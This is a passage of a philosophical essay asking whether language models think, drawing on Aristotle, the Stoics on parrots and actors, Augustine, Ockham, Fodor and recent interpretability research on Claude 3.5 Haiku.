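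In their view, human worth does not depend on the answer. They write that an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else, because dignity does not depend on using one's abilities. By the same reasoning, someone who can no longer speak keeps their dignity.

Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in an encyclical, a papal letter with more authority than a departmental note. The Vatican's notice of publication, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives the encyclical's theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. The theme and the date both suggest a concern with what machines may do to people, which is a separate question from whether machines think.

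### The argument from life

Giannakidou and Mari start from Aristotle and reach a stronger conclusion about ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the company OpenAI. They hold that it does not think or understand because it lacks logos, and that it lacks logos "by definition", being inanimate and without language. They also have an argument about truth, which does not need the premise about life. The argument from life is short:

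1. Only living things have logos.
2. ChatGPT is not alive.
3. So ChatGPT lacks logos.

Aristotle uses "living" in two ways, and each causes a difficulty for the argument. In one passage of *De Anima*, he says that "living" may mean thinking, perceiving, moving or feeding, and that people call a thing alive if it does any one of these. In that sense, premise 1 is true of anything whose logos consists in thinking. But then nobody can establish premise 2 without first showing that ChatGPT does not think, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

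Elsewhere Aristotle defines life as self-nutrition and growth. ChatGPT does neither, so premise 2 is true. On this definition, premise 1 is a generalisation from the plants and animals he knew, and he limits it to mortal beings. He says the intellect alone can exist apart from the other powers, and he assigns thought to humans "and possibly another order like man or superior to him". He was presumably thinking of something divine, not a machine, but he did not consider feeding part of thinking.

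Some modern interpreters go further and read Aristotle as a forerunner of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so that different materials could in principle support the same state. (The Vatican document uses "functionalist" to mean valuing people by the work they can do.) Gabbe, who finds this reading in Nussbaum and Putnam and in Shields, summarises the argument for it. Aristotle defines anger as a movement of a certain kind of body, produced by a certain cause and aimed at a certain end. The desire for revenge cannot simply be the boiling of the blood, because blood can boil without it. In *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, Sorabji adds that *De Anima* often treats the soul as the capacities themselves. On the functionalist reading, if a machine had the right capacities, it would hardly matter that it could not digest food.

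Gabbe rejects the functionalist reading and gives three reasons to doubt its account of the passage on anger. Its defenders think Aristotle was arguing against a soul that can exist without a body. If so, it is unclear why he used fear and anger as examples when he had just said thinking was the hard case. It is also unclear why he called the question difficult, since anyone can notice that anger affects the body. Finally, Plato had already described this effect, saying that anger heats the blood and makes the heart pound.

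*De Anima* also contains direct evidence against functionalism. Aristotle criticises earlier thinkers for fitting a soul into a body without saying what kind of body it had to be, and holds that a form can exist only in "a matter of its own appropriate to it", just as an axe made of wool would not cut. A functionalist can reply that bronze and iron both make good axes, so more than one material may be appropriate. To rule out a computer, Giannakidou and Mari would have to explain why its materials are more like wool than like iron. Aristotle's theory of the intellect does not supply the explanation. If thinking has no organ, then neither circuits nor brains can think, so anyone who believes that people think with their brains cannot use that theory to exclude machines.

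### The argument from judgement

Giannakidou and Mari's other argument begins with what people do when they assert something:

1. To assert something sincerely, a speaker must judge that it is true.
2. This judgement draws on evidence about the world and on the speaker's own beliefs and preferences.
3. ChatGPT has no contact with the world and no beliefs or preferences of its own.
4. So ChatGPT cannot judge, and only mimics assertion.

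They support premise 1 with examples of usage. Someone looking at the rain says "It is raining". "It must be raining" would be odd, because "must" marks a conclusion the speaker has inferred, and "may" marks an even weaker commitment. They write the strength of a judgement as μ(*p* | *C* ∩ *B*), where *p* is what the speaker asserts, *C* is the content the speaker has received and *B* is the speaker's beliefs and preferences. ChatGPT has *C*, in the form of text, but they say that it lacks *B* and has no notion of truth beyond what occurs most often in its data. They conclude that it cannot lie, since a liar has to know the truth.

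This argument would also exclude the oak, which is alive, and could in principle admit a machine. The part about preferences is weaker. Giannakidou and Mari accept that a woman who hates Russian novels, and wishes that Ariadne had not read *War and Peace*, will still truthfully say that Ariadne read it. Her preferences matter when she is asked whether the book is a masterpiece. A system without preferences might therefore be able to judge who had read a novel even if it could not hold an opinion about the novel. It would need some background beliefs to tell a reliable source from a liar, but these beliefs are not feelings.

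Contact with the world matters more. Like models, people learn a great deal from texts. Nobody now alive saw the tyrant Peisistratus ask the Athenians for an army, but historians judge that he did. Giannakidou and Mari can reply that a person can look out of the window, at least when the question is about rain. But a developer can connect a model to a camera, or let it run an experiment and read the result. If the model then withdrew a false statement about the weather, its critics could no longer object that it had no contact with the world, and would have to explain what was missing from the way it observed the world. Giannakidou and Mari suggest an answer from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, that a judge has to care about the difference between true and false.

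McCready-Flora's study of belief in Aristotle makes this demand more exact. He finds three marks that separate belief from the imagination that animals share. A believer treats some facts as evidence for others, holds things to be more or less likely, and cannot believe at will. People can't choose a belief, because a belief is supposed to be true, but they can picture a thing whenever they like. Neither the first nor the third mark is defined in terms of life, and a questioner could look for both in a machine. To look for the first, they could give the machine good and bad objections. To look for the third, they could ask it to defend a falsehood and see what it said once the exercise was over.

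The third mark is emotion. Aristotle says that people are afraid as soon as they judge something to be dangerous, but when they merely imagine it they are as unaffected as someone looking at a painting of it. He connects fear and anger with changes around the heart, so on his account a thing without a living body could not respond with fear. It might correctly conclude from the evidence that a house was on fire, but without alarm. People also have beliefs about the diagonal of a square, usually without feeling any alarm about it. The third mark therefore gives an Aristotelian little reason to doubt that a machine has beliefs about geometry, but more reason to doubt that it has beliefs about harm and injustice, which Aristotle says in the *Politics* are what humans have speech to discuss.

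## Speech without reason: parrots, children and actors

A parrot breathes, feeds and takes fright, so it has everything that the argument from life demands. It can also learn to say "It is day", but few people would say that it had told them the time. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, tried to explain what such a bird fails to do. Their answer bears on the evidence claim because it concerns creatures that produce the right words but, in the Stoics' view, do not reason. Almost none of the Stoics' own writing on language survives, so the account comes from later authors, some of them hostile.

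### From noise to what someone says

The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925) that the Stoics distinguished three levels of sound. The widest is *phonē*, voice or sound, which includes mere noise such as a groan. Some sound is also *lexis*, articulate sound that a person could write down in letters. Lexis can be meaningless, as in the Stoic example "blituri", a nonsense word. "Day" is also lexis, and it has a meaning but does not state anything. Some lexis is also *logos*, which always has a meaning and comes from the mind, as in the statement "It is day".

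This definition requires logos to have a meaning and to come from thought, and a parrot's words may meet only the first requirement. A hearer understands the bird's "It is day", but the words are not logos if they do not come from the bird's own thought. Listening more carefully to the sound will not show whether they do.

The Stoics also distinguished voicing a sound from expressing a *lekton* (plural *lekta*), which is what someone says by means of an utterance. When someone says "It is day", the lekton is that it is day. They held that the sound is a body, because it travels from speaker to hearer and affects the hearer, whereas a lekton has no body and cannot act on anything. If someone shouts "It is day", the sound can wake a sleeper who knows no English, but that sleeper will not grasp the lekton.

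The Stoics held that a lekton cannot act on the mind, which makes it hard to see how the mind could grasp one. Achard (2001), in *Philosophie antique. Logos endiathetos et théorie des lekta chez les Stoïciens*, points to their answer, which the sceptic Sextus Empiricus preserved. A trainer sometimes takes hold of a boy's hands and moves them, and sometimes stands back and makes the movements for the boy to copy. Black and white things, and bodies generally, affect the mind as the trainer's hands affect the boy. With a lekton, the mind is like the boy who watches and copies. A parrot reproduces only the sound of speech, but Achard infers from the Stoic comparison that the mind reproduces the lekton's form.

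The Stoics recognised several kinds of lekta, including judgements, questions, commands, oaths and forms of address. In the Greek text given in the Logic Museum's *Talk:Stoics*, "It is day" expresses a judgement, which is true if it is day and false if it is not. "Is it day?" expresses a question, which is neither true nor false, and which a listener can answer with a nod. Assaturian argues in *Why Children, Parrots, and Actors Cannot Speak* that the Stoics sorted lekta by the act a speaker performs in expressing them, such as asserting, asking or ordering. Modern philosophers call these speech acts. On this interpretation, nobody expresses a complete lekton without performing a speech act, so a parrot that expressed the lekton "It is day" would be asserting that it was day.

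### Inner and uttered logos

In *Against the Professors*, Sextus reports that certain "Dogmatists" thought inner logos, rather than uttered logos, sets humans apart from other animals, since crows, parrots and jays also utter articulate sounds. They held that other animals have impressions too, but that only humans can combine them and move from one to the next. Humans can therefore grasp the pattern "if this, then that" and take one thing as a sign of another.

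The Stoic conditional "If it is day, it is light" shows what the ability to infer adds to perception and speech. A parrot can see light and say "It is day", but a person in a shuttered room who hears that it is day can infer that it is light outside without seeing it.

Manetti, in *«Lógos endiáthetos» e «lógos prophorikós» nel dibattito antico sulla razionalità animale*, supports this reading by tracing Sextus's adjectives *metabatikē* and *synthetikē* through a treatise on inference by the Epicurean Philodemus. There, the noun related to *metabatikē* refers to the step from things people have experienced to things they have not, such as from the deaths they know of to the conclusion that people everywhere are mortal. The noun related to *synthetikē* refers to the joining of ideas that completes an inference. So the combining that Sextus mentions includes drawing inferences as well as picturing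 a man's body on a horse's legs.

The Stoics thought other animals had some mental life. In a passage that Manetti quotes, Chrysippus, the third head of the school, says that animals can tell foods apart, avoid cliffs and recognise some connections as necessary, at least natural ones if not logical ones. On this account, expecting light after dawn differs only slightly from inferring it, and Chrysippus's own example of a dog that seems to reason about a trail makes the difference look even smaller.

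Sextus's report also conflicts with another Stoic source. Diogenes of Babylon, a later head of the school, held that an animal's voice is only air struck by impulse, whereas a human voice is articulate and comes from reason, which matures at fourteen. His account implies that a parrot has no articulate speech. Manetti concludes that Sextus probably meant the Stoics but probably misreported them. The conflict is smaller if Diogenes had ordinary animal cries in mind, since Sextus's examples are all birds that mimic people.

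### Whether inner logos is inner speech

Sextus explains inner logos through inference and doesn't mention silent words, so *Logos prophorikos and logos endiathetos* questions whether "inner" and "outer" are the right translations. The phrase "inner logos" still sounds like Plato's silent conversation, and Manetti traces the distinction between inner and outer logos back to Plato.

Several leading scholars have held that thought, for the Stoics, takes place in language. Achard quotes the strongest statement of this view from Gérard Verbeke, who wrote that there is no thought without words. Its defenders can cite the Stoic description of thought as able to speak and as putting into words what a person receives from an impression. Achard argues for the opposite view:

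1. Inner logos reproduces the form of lekta.
2. Lekta are different in kind from language.
3. So inner logos is not linguistic.

There is good evidence for premise 2. The Stoics studied grammatical mistakes and ambiguous wording under the heading of language, and valid arguments and fallacies under lekta. But the conclusion does not follow, because the spoken sentence "It is day" also corresponds in form to a lekton and is linguistic. A silent sentence could correspond to the lekton in the same way. Achard's argument shows that the content of a Greek speaker's thought is not itself Greek, but the speaker may still use Greek sentences to think it.

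### Words in their place

Sextus turned the Stoics' concession about birds against them:

1. Parrots have uttered logos.
2. Uttered logos has no foundation without inner logos.
3. So parrots have inner logos.

This argument applies the evidence claim to birds. The philosopher Porphyry argued similarly in the third century AD, asking why an animal that speaks should not first think what it is about to say. A Stoic who rejects premise 2 has to admit that words can be spoken without thought, and so that speech alone is no evidence of reason. A Stoic could instead reject premise 1 and say that a parrot's words only resemble logos, as Chrysippus seems to have done.

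The Roman scholar Varro derives the Latin verb *loqui*, "to speak", from *locus*, "place". The derivation is fanciful, but Varro uses it to introduce a view he credits to Chrysippus. On this view, someone who utters words before being able to put each in its place only seems to speak. The utterances of ravens, crows and children just starting to talk are not words, just as an image of a man is not a man. A real speaker puts each word in its place "with understanding", and so brings out what he has in mind.

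Assaturian combines Varro's report with Sextus's to reconstruct the full requirements for genuine speech. A speaker needs a stock of concepts, a grasp of what follows from them and the ability to consider an impression inwardly before accepting it. The speaker must also know how words fit together and independently arrange them to express a particular lekton. A parrot that says "It is day" doesn't meet this last condition, because its trainer put the words in the right order.

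Children are a harder case, because a two-year-old who points at the window and shouts "Day!" has noticed something and wants someone else to notice it. On Assaturian's account, the child is not yet genuinely speaking because it has too few concepts and only partly grasps how they connect. But if reason arrives only at fourteen, a girl of thirteen who opens the shutters and says "It is day" has asserted nothing, which is hard to believe. Varro mentions only children who are beginning to talk, so it makes more sense to treat fourteen as the age when reason is complete and to suppose that children genuinely speak well before then. On any reading, every genuine speaker once copied words as a child, so a creature that begins by copying may still come to mean what it says.

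### The actor and the papyrus

Unlike the parrot, an actor can reason. But if she cries "It is day!" during an evening performance, she is neither lying nor mistaken, and nobody in the audience will correct her.

The evidence that Chrysippus discussed actors is poor, consisting of one line in a damaged papyrus of his *Logical Investigations* from Herculaneum. According to the line, actors "express and signify" things but do not swear, command, pray, question or inquire. As Assaturian acknowledges, the line appears only in Marrone's 1997 edition, and not in von Arnim's of 1905 or Hülser's of 1987. The text just before it is lost. Assaturian therefore asks what would follow if the line were genuine. If it is not, we still have Varro's evidence for Chrysippus's view of birds and children, but no Stoic text compares them with actors.

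The line is also puzzling because Diogenes Laertius reports that the "things" (*pragmata*) people express are lekta. If so, actors express lekta and ought to be performing speech acts, which contradicts the line. Assaturian discusses Ada Bronowski's rival interpretation, on which the actor voices articulate sounds without saying anything, because the character who would say it does not exist. But according to the line, actors do express something. Assaturian's solution is that every lekton is a pragma, or meaning, but some meanings are not lekta. When an actor says "It is day," the words have their usual meaning, so the audience can follow the plot, but nobody has asserted that it is day.

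The text after the line deals with the sorites, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, which may explain why Chrysippus mentioned actors. If someone asks "Is it day?" every minute from noon to midnight, the right answer changes from yes to no, but it doesn't seem to change at any particular minute. On one modern interpretation, some sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. At dusk, "It is day" would then express no judgement, although it would still have a meaning, unlike "blituri". Assaturian suggests that Chrysippus was comparing such sentences to an actor's lines. This reading would make the line about actors fit the surrounding text, which is some reason to take it seriously.

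According to Assaturian, the parrot, the child and the actor do not speak genuinely, because none of them independently arranges words to express a lekton. The actor fails to do this only during the play, when she recites memorised words that someone else put together. She can speak genuinely at other times.

But the speaker's purpose matters more than who composed the words. An actor who improvises the line "It is day" makes up the words but asserts nothing, because she is not using them to tell anyone that it is day. A witness who repeats an oath after a clerk, word for word, has sworn it, and the Athenian litigant who recited a speech he had bought really did accuse his opponent. Assaturian's requirement does cover this, since the speaker must arrange the words *in order to* express a lekton, but the purpose matters more than the arranging.

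### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, made the parrot a common image for AI. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using statistics about how words combine but without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" refers to the chance involved in picking each token. The paper also warns that readers supply the meaning themselves, because they tend to treat fluent text as someone's attempt to communicate.

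A language model differs from the Stoics' parrot in how it produces sentences. A real parrot that says "It is day, so open the shutters" has almost certainly heard those words together. A language model regularly produces sentences that nobody has written before, so it does put words in their places, as Varro required. Bender and her colleagues denied that it does so with understanding, which Varro also required but a listener cannot hear.

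Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree that the metaphor suited earlier models, but argue that it no longer fits "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a chain of thought before answering. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and behaviour alone can amount to it.
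2. Reasoning models solve problems by producing, testing and revising their own steps.
3. So reasoning models reason.

The parrot and the model differ on premise 2. A parrot learns nothing from hearing itself say "It is day", but a model might write that it is noon in Athens on a December day, then that New York is seven hours behind, and use both lines to conclude that it is still dark in New York. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they answer at once. Kempt and Lavie also worry that people who think of a chatbot as a parrot will underestimate it and so be more exposed to its risks.

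A Stoic would object to premise 1, because for the Stoics the behaviour of speaking is never enough. Kempt and Lavie themselves think that these models lack understanding and a grounding in the world, and they call the models' reasoning brittle, though they expect it to improve. They therefore accept much of what Bender and her colleagues said about meaning, but they reject the parrot as a picture of what models can do. The Stoics treated inference and understanding as a single power, inner logos. If Kempt and Lavie are right that a model can have inference without understanding, following "if this, then that" is no longer a sign of the whole power.

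In one experiment, a model did as well on some tasks when meaningless filler replaced its written steps, or chain of thought, although it failed when it had neither. At least in those cases, the model's reasoning did not depend on the words in the chain of thought. This counts against treating a chain of thought as the model's inner logos, since it may be more uttered logos. It also counts against comparing the model to a parrot, because a system that reaches the right answer using meaningless filler is not repeating a solution it has read.

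### The chatbot as an actor

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, that fits its training and the conversation so far. People can then say that the character believes it is day, or wants to help, without claiming that the underlying model believes or wants anything.

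This actor improvises, so it would pass a test based only on who arranged the words. It differs from the Stoic actor, who can go outside the morning after the play and say "It is day" in earnest. Shanahan and his colleagues think that there is no other speaker behind a chatbot's characters, so that it is "role play all the way down". If they are right, a chatbot, like a parrot, never speaks genuinely.

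They illustrate this with a guessing game. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up and has the chatbot generate the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, always one consistent with its earlier replies. A person who had thought of a pencil would say "a pencil" every time. Varro requires speech to bring out something the speaker has in mind, and the chatbot's claim to have thought of an object did not do so. But a model that wrote "pencil" in its chain of thought before the first question, and could still read that text at the end, would have a settled answer to give.

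The comparison with an actor also weakens when the role never changes. An actor's "It is day" is not an assertion partly because everyone in the theatre knows that she is not telling them the time. Someone who asks a chatbot for the time is not watching a play, and may act on the answer. But a listener's trust is not enough to make words an assertion. A parrot that says "It is day" has not told its owner anything, even if he gets out of bed because of it.

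### How a language model meets the Stoic conditions

A model's text counts as lexis, because Diogenes Laertius allows for written words. It also has a meaning that readers can grasp, as an actor's lines do. A model usually arranges the words itself, though it can reproduce a memorised passage, as people can. It can also go from "It is day" to "It is light", and through much longer arguments, so its behaviour meets the condition that Sextus reports.

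A Stoic could reply that inference must begin from impressions, and that a model trained only on text has never had an impression of daylight. But the Stoics also held that people learn some things by reasoning rather than through the senses, including that the gods exist. A Stoic could add that a computer has no soul to receive impressions. That may be so, but the Stoics had a different reason for denying that parrots speak, since they thought parrots have both souls and impressions.

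The real dispute is over whether the speaker understands the words, has something in mind and uses the words to express it. Assaturian places inner logos in the pause between receiving an impression and responding to it, when a person can assent to the impression or withhold assent. One could test a language model for something similar by telling it that it is day when a clock it can read shows midnight. If the model agreed, it would be behaving like the parrot. If it replied that the clock shows midnight, it would be doing what a person does when withholding assent, but a critic could still say that it had no impression to withhold assent from.

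The Stoics did not have to answer that critic, because their parrots could do so little with words. If a bird says "It is day" at midnight and cannot say whether it is light, its owner has good reason to think it doesn't understand. That reason does not apply to a machine that does not make such mistakes, but the Stoic texts do not settle whether doing everything the parrot cannot do would be enough for understanding.

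## A language of the mind that is no spoken language

Augustine of Hippo, the North African bishop and theologian, believed that people can repeat words silently without thinking about what they mean, much as a parrot does aloud. Someone who runs through a poem in his head has the words, the number of syllables and even the tune, but for Augustine none of these is the word that thinking consists of. He makes the point in Book XV of *On the Trinity*, finished around 420 and quoted here from the translation on New Advent, a Catholic website.

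### Augustine's word of the heart

Augustine looked for something in the human mind that resembles the divine Word of John's Gospel. He proposed "the thought that is formed by the thing which we know", which he called a word spoken in the heart. He said this word is "neither Greek nor Latin" and comes before any sound and before the thought of any sound. A Latin or Greek word was unsuitable because it belongs to one people's language and reaches a hearer as sound.

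Suppose a woman knows that the village well is dry. She can say so in Latin or in Greek, or shake her head at a stranger carrying a bucket. Augustine would treat all three as signs of one inner word. He gives a similar example from the Gospel, where Peter beckons to another disciple instead of asking aloud whom Jesus means. If the woman silently practises her Latin sentence, she is only rehearsing the sign. She could also rehearse a sentence in a language she did not know, without having any thought that the sentence expressed.

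Plato's silent conversation ends when the soul settles on a statement. Augustine also describes a mind that tosses something to and fro, but he says that a true word forms only when the mind arrives at something it knows and takes its form from that. A lucky guess is therefore not a true word, even though it is correct. A person in doubt can still have a true word about the doubt itself, and a liar has one too, since he knows that he is lying. Augustine is less strict about where knowledge comes from. He accepts testimony, without which, he says, people would not know that there is an ocean, so someone who learns from other people's words can still have an inner word of their own.

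Cary's *Inner Word* discusses the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's objection that Augustine's inner word seems to have nothing to do with language. A sentence has parts that can be reused in other sentences, but Augustine does not say whether the thought that the well is dry has separate parts for the well and for dryness. Without such parts, it is hard to see how the woman could combine this thought with the thought that dry wells need deepening and conclude that this well needs it.

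### A debate in Baghdad

If thought belongs to no particular language, the rules of good reasoning ought to hold for speakers of every language. Abu Bishr Matta, a Christian who translated Aristotle into Arabic, and the grammarian Abu Sa'id al-Sirafi debated this before the vizier Ibn al-Furat in Baghdad in 932. Matta maintained that nobody could tell truth from falsehood without logic. The surviving report, which Margoliouth translated in *The Discussion Between Abu Bishr Matta and Abu Sa'id al-Sirafi* (1905), favours al-Sirafi. Palenko writes, in an article on al-Tawhidi's *Enjoyment and Conviviality Book*, that al-Tawhidi, who wrote the report, had studied grammar with al-Sirafi. Margoliouth suspects that Matta said rather more than the report records.

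Matta compared logic to a balance, which shows what is too heavy and what is too light. Al-Sirafi answered that a balance cannot show whether the thing on it is gold or lead. He then asked why Turks, Indians, Persians and Arabs should accept logic as their judge when a Greek had invented it in Greek. Matta replied that all people are alike in what the intellect grasps, just as four and four are eight in every nation. Al-Sirafi said that if every question were that obvious, nobody would disagree about anything. He argued that people reach ideas only through language, so Matta was in effect inviting them to learn Greek. Matta did not know Greek and worked from Syriac translations.

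Al-Sirafi next asked about the Arabic particle *wa*, "and". Matta said the question belonged to grammar, which deals with sound, whereas logic deals with meaning. But *wa* can also introduce an oath, and in "I went out and Zaid was standing" it means something like "while". A logician who treats it as simply joining two statements will misread the argument.

Another of al-Sirafi's examples weakens his case. Matta accepted the sentence "Zaid is the best of his brothers". Al-Sirafi said it was wrong, because Zaid is not one of his own brothers and so cannot be the best of them, though he can be the best of *the* brothers. He offered this as a lesson in Arabic, but the same reasoning applies in English. The example shows that a person has to know a language well to find out what thought a sentence expresses, but not that the thought belongs to that language.

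He also taunted Matta by saying that without Arabic his art would have no name. The name, *mantiq*, comes from the verb *nataqa*, "to speak", and is related to *nutq*, "speech". Philosophers who wrote in Arabic also used *nutq* for reason, so their phrase for "rational animal", *hayawan natiq*, could also mean "speaking animal". Alfarabi, Matta's younger colleague, wrote in his *Enumeration of the Sciences* that the ancients applied *nutq* to spoken words, to thoughts in the soul and to the soul's power of understanding. *Nutq* had come to share many of the meanings of *logos*.

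Alfarabi had a better answer to al-Sirafi than Matta's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Philosophy of Language and Logic* quotes him as saying that grammar gives rules for the expressions of one community, whereas logic gives rules common to the expressions of all communities. Avicenna, who died in 1037, thought that even this tied logic too closely to expressions, and held that the laws of logic are not about words. But he conceded that people need words to follow those laws, because they cannot arrange meanings without imagining the words for them. He described reasoning as "a dialogue with oneself by means of imagined expressions".

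### Ockham's mental sentences

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan friar, gave the inner word a grammar in his *Summa Logicae*, a logic textbook of about 1323. In Paul Vincent Spade's translation, *From His Summa of Logic, Part I*, Ockham distinguishes written, spoken and conceived terms, and identifies the conceived ones with Augustine's words that belong to no language. He says they are parts of mental propositions, as nouns and verbs are parts of spoken ones. The thought that the well is dry therefore has parts that can recur in other thoughts.

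For Ockham, a concept signifies naturally. The concept of a dog signifies dogs without anyone having agreed that it should, and nobody can decide to make it signify cats. The words "dog" and *canis* signify dogs only by convention, so speakers could change what they signify. Ockham calls such words "subordinated" to the concept, but he does not think they name it. A man who says "A dog barked" is talking about a dog, not his idea of one. The word signifies the same animals as the concept, and if the concept came to signify something else, the word would automatically signify that too.

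In *Summa Logicae*, Book I, Chapter 3, Ockham argues that a mental language has only the grammatical features that signification requires. The test is whether changing a feature can make a true sentence false. Changing *Homo est animal* ("A man is an animal") to *Homo est animalia* ("A man is animals") does so, and mental nouns therefore have number. They lack gender, because changing *Homo est albus* ("A man is white") to *Homo est alba* only breaks agreement. Mental verbs have tense, mood, person and voice, but not conjugations. Mental language also lacks synonyms, because speakers use them for ornament and a single concept can signify everything they do.

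The Latin sentence *Mariam Iohannes amat* and the English sentence "John loves Mary" would have one mental counterpart:

| What the sentence has to convey | Latin | English | Mental sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | *Iohannes*, *Mariam* | "John", "Mary" | concepts of John and Mary |
| What one feels for the other, and when | *amat* | "loves" | concept of loving, active and present |
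| Who loves whom | the ending of *Mariam* | word order | a distinction between lover and loved |
| Nothing that affects its truth | conjugation of *amat* | spelling and sound | no counterpart |

The third row is a problem for Ockham. He says that mental nouns have case, which Latin uses to mark the person loved, but English marks that person by word order. In 1957 the philosopher Peter Geach complained that Ockham had merely transferred features of Latin to the mind and then used them to explain Latin. Al-Sirafi had similarly accused Matta of passing off Greek as logic.

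Spade (1980), in *Synonymy and Equivocation in Ockham's Mental Language*, shows how hard it is to answer Geach. If mental language contains every grammatical device that affects truth in any spoken language, it will have both case endings and fixed word order, though either would be enough. If it contains only the devices common to all languages, it may contain none. Ockham could say that mental language marks the difference between lover and loved in its own way, but Spade points out that he would then have said what mental grammar must achieve without giving any of its rules.

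The ban on synonyms is also a problem. Chalmers (1999), in *Is there synonymy in Ockham's mental language?*, compares the expressions "man and (cat or dog)" and "(man and cat) or (man and dog)". They are equivalent, but the first is built around "and" and the second around "or". A mental language that can combine its terms freely can form both, so it will contain synonyms. Spade would deny that these are synonymous, since on his reading of Ockham two mental expressions signify in the same way only if they have the same concepts in the same construction. Chalmers replies that this rules out mental synonyms by definition. Ockham can still hold that "sofa" and "couch" share one concept, but he will find it much harder to exclude synonymous phrases.

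### Fodor's language of thought

Philosophers largely lost interest in mental language after the Middle Ages, until the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this theory, believing that whales are mammals consists in standing in the right relation to a mental sentence with that meaning. If a person also has the mental sentence "Moby Dick is a whale", the two can cause a third, "Moby Dick is a mammal". Fodor meant this literally. The mental state of someone who intends to buy bread and post a letter contains the same mental sentence that occurs in someone who intends only to buy bread.

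In 1975 Fodor argued that psychologists' best theories already presupposed such a language. He later relied heavily on an argument from "systematicity", the way in which some abilities to think come together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought* traces its pattern to Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics, which Fodor applied to thought. The argument runs:

1. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
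2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
3. So thoughts probably have parts that combine as words do.

A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook can ask where the station is but cannot say that the station is closed, because he learned each phrase whole. If premise 1 were false, people's thinking would be limited in the same way, but nobody's seems to be.

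The conclusion still does not establish a language of thought. A map that can show a church north of a mill can also show a mill north of a church, using the same two symbols, but a map is not a sentence. Fodor's defenders answer that maps cannot express some kinds of thought, such as that the church is *not* north of the mill, or that if the bridge is down, either the ferry is running or the village is cut off. People do think such things, which is good evidence that some thoughts have a structure like that of sentences.

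Daniel Dennett objected to Fodor's theory in a review, arguing that a system can have what looks like a belief without containing any sentence that states it. A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program stated such a rule. Fodor replied that the program does represent positions on the board, and that its habit of moving the queen early comes from how it handles those representations. He required explicit sentences only for thoughts that play a causal part in thinking, not for every rule that thinking obeys. This reply saves his theory, but in making it he concedes that an observer cannot read off a system's inner sentences from what it does.

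Neural networks present the main challenge to premise 2. A network may have no separate piece of activity that stands for John in both thoughts. If it can still handle both, systematicity has another explanation. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that systematicity is no accident in people, whereas one could build an unsystematic network just as easily as a systematic one. That was a reasonable answer when networks were small and researchers trained them on a few chosen examples. It is weaker against a network trained on a vast amount of human writing. Names and verbs constantly appear in new arrangements in that writing, so a network that ignored this would predict the text badly.

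### Speech as a translation

Augustine, Ockham and Fodor held that a speaker puts into words a thought that is not in a spoken language such as English or Latin. If they are right, a creature might have thoughts without having the words to express them. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, suggests that people who say they do not think in words, and even chimpanzees, could have a mental language.

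Words might also occur without the thought, which is a more serious problem for the claim that language is evidence of a mind. On Ockham's account, a spoken sentence is connected to a mental one only by convention, and a convention leaves patterns that can be copied. A clerk with good enough tables could turn *Mariam Iohannes amat* into "John loves Mary" without knowing that the sentence was about love. Someone who heard only the English could not tell whether the translator had understood it.

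Matta may have been a little like that clerk. Margoliouth says that Matta's translations of Aristotle contain absurdities, and blames them more on his ignorance of the subjects than on his poor Arabic. He adds that anyone without philosophical training would translate Kant just as badly, however good their English. The absurdities exposed Matta's lack of understanding. If going straight from words to words always produced nonsense eventually, long stretches of good sense would still be strong evidence of thought. So the theory of mental language does not refute the claim that speech is evidence of thought, but it makes the claim depend on how long a speaker can make sense by going straight from words to words.

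Language models pose a problem for Fodor's followers, who infer mental sentences in people partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. If a model that can discuss John's love for Mary can discuss Mary's love for John equally well, they should either infer mental sentences in the model too or admit that something else can explain the pattern, which would weaken their argument about people. They could look for a difference in how people and models acquire the ability, but that means examining more than the words they produce.

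### Features that several languages share

Augustine thought that God sees the inner word directly, while human hearers must rely on signs. Researchers studying a language model have more access than those hearers because they can record all of its internal activity, though they cannot yet interpret most of it.

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's internal activity using components called features, only a few of which are active at any one time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a particular prompt.

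The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, many of the same features for smallness and for opposites became active, and these activated features for largeness. Other features, specific to each language, then steered the model towards "big", *grand* or the Chinese equivalent. To test this account, the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a word meaning "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word for "cold". The shared features therefore helped to produce the answer rather than merely accompanying it. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

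This is evidence against one version of the clerk analogy, in which the clerk keeps a separate set of tables for each language. The model's French answer depended on activity it also used for Chinese, so it had learned something more general than which French words follow which.

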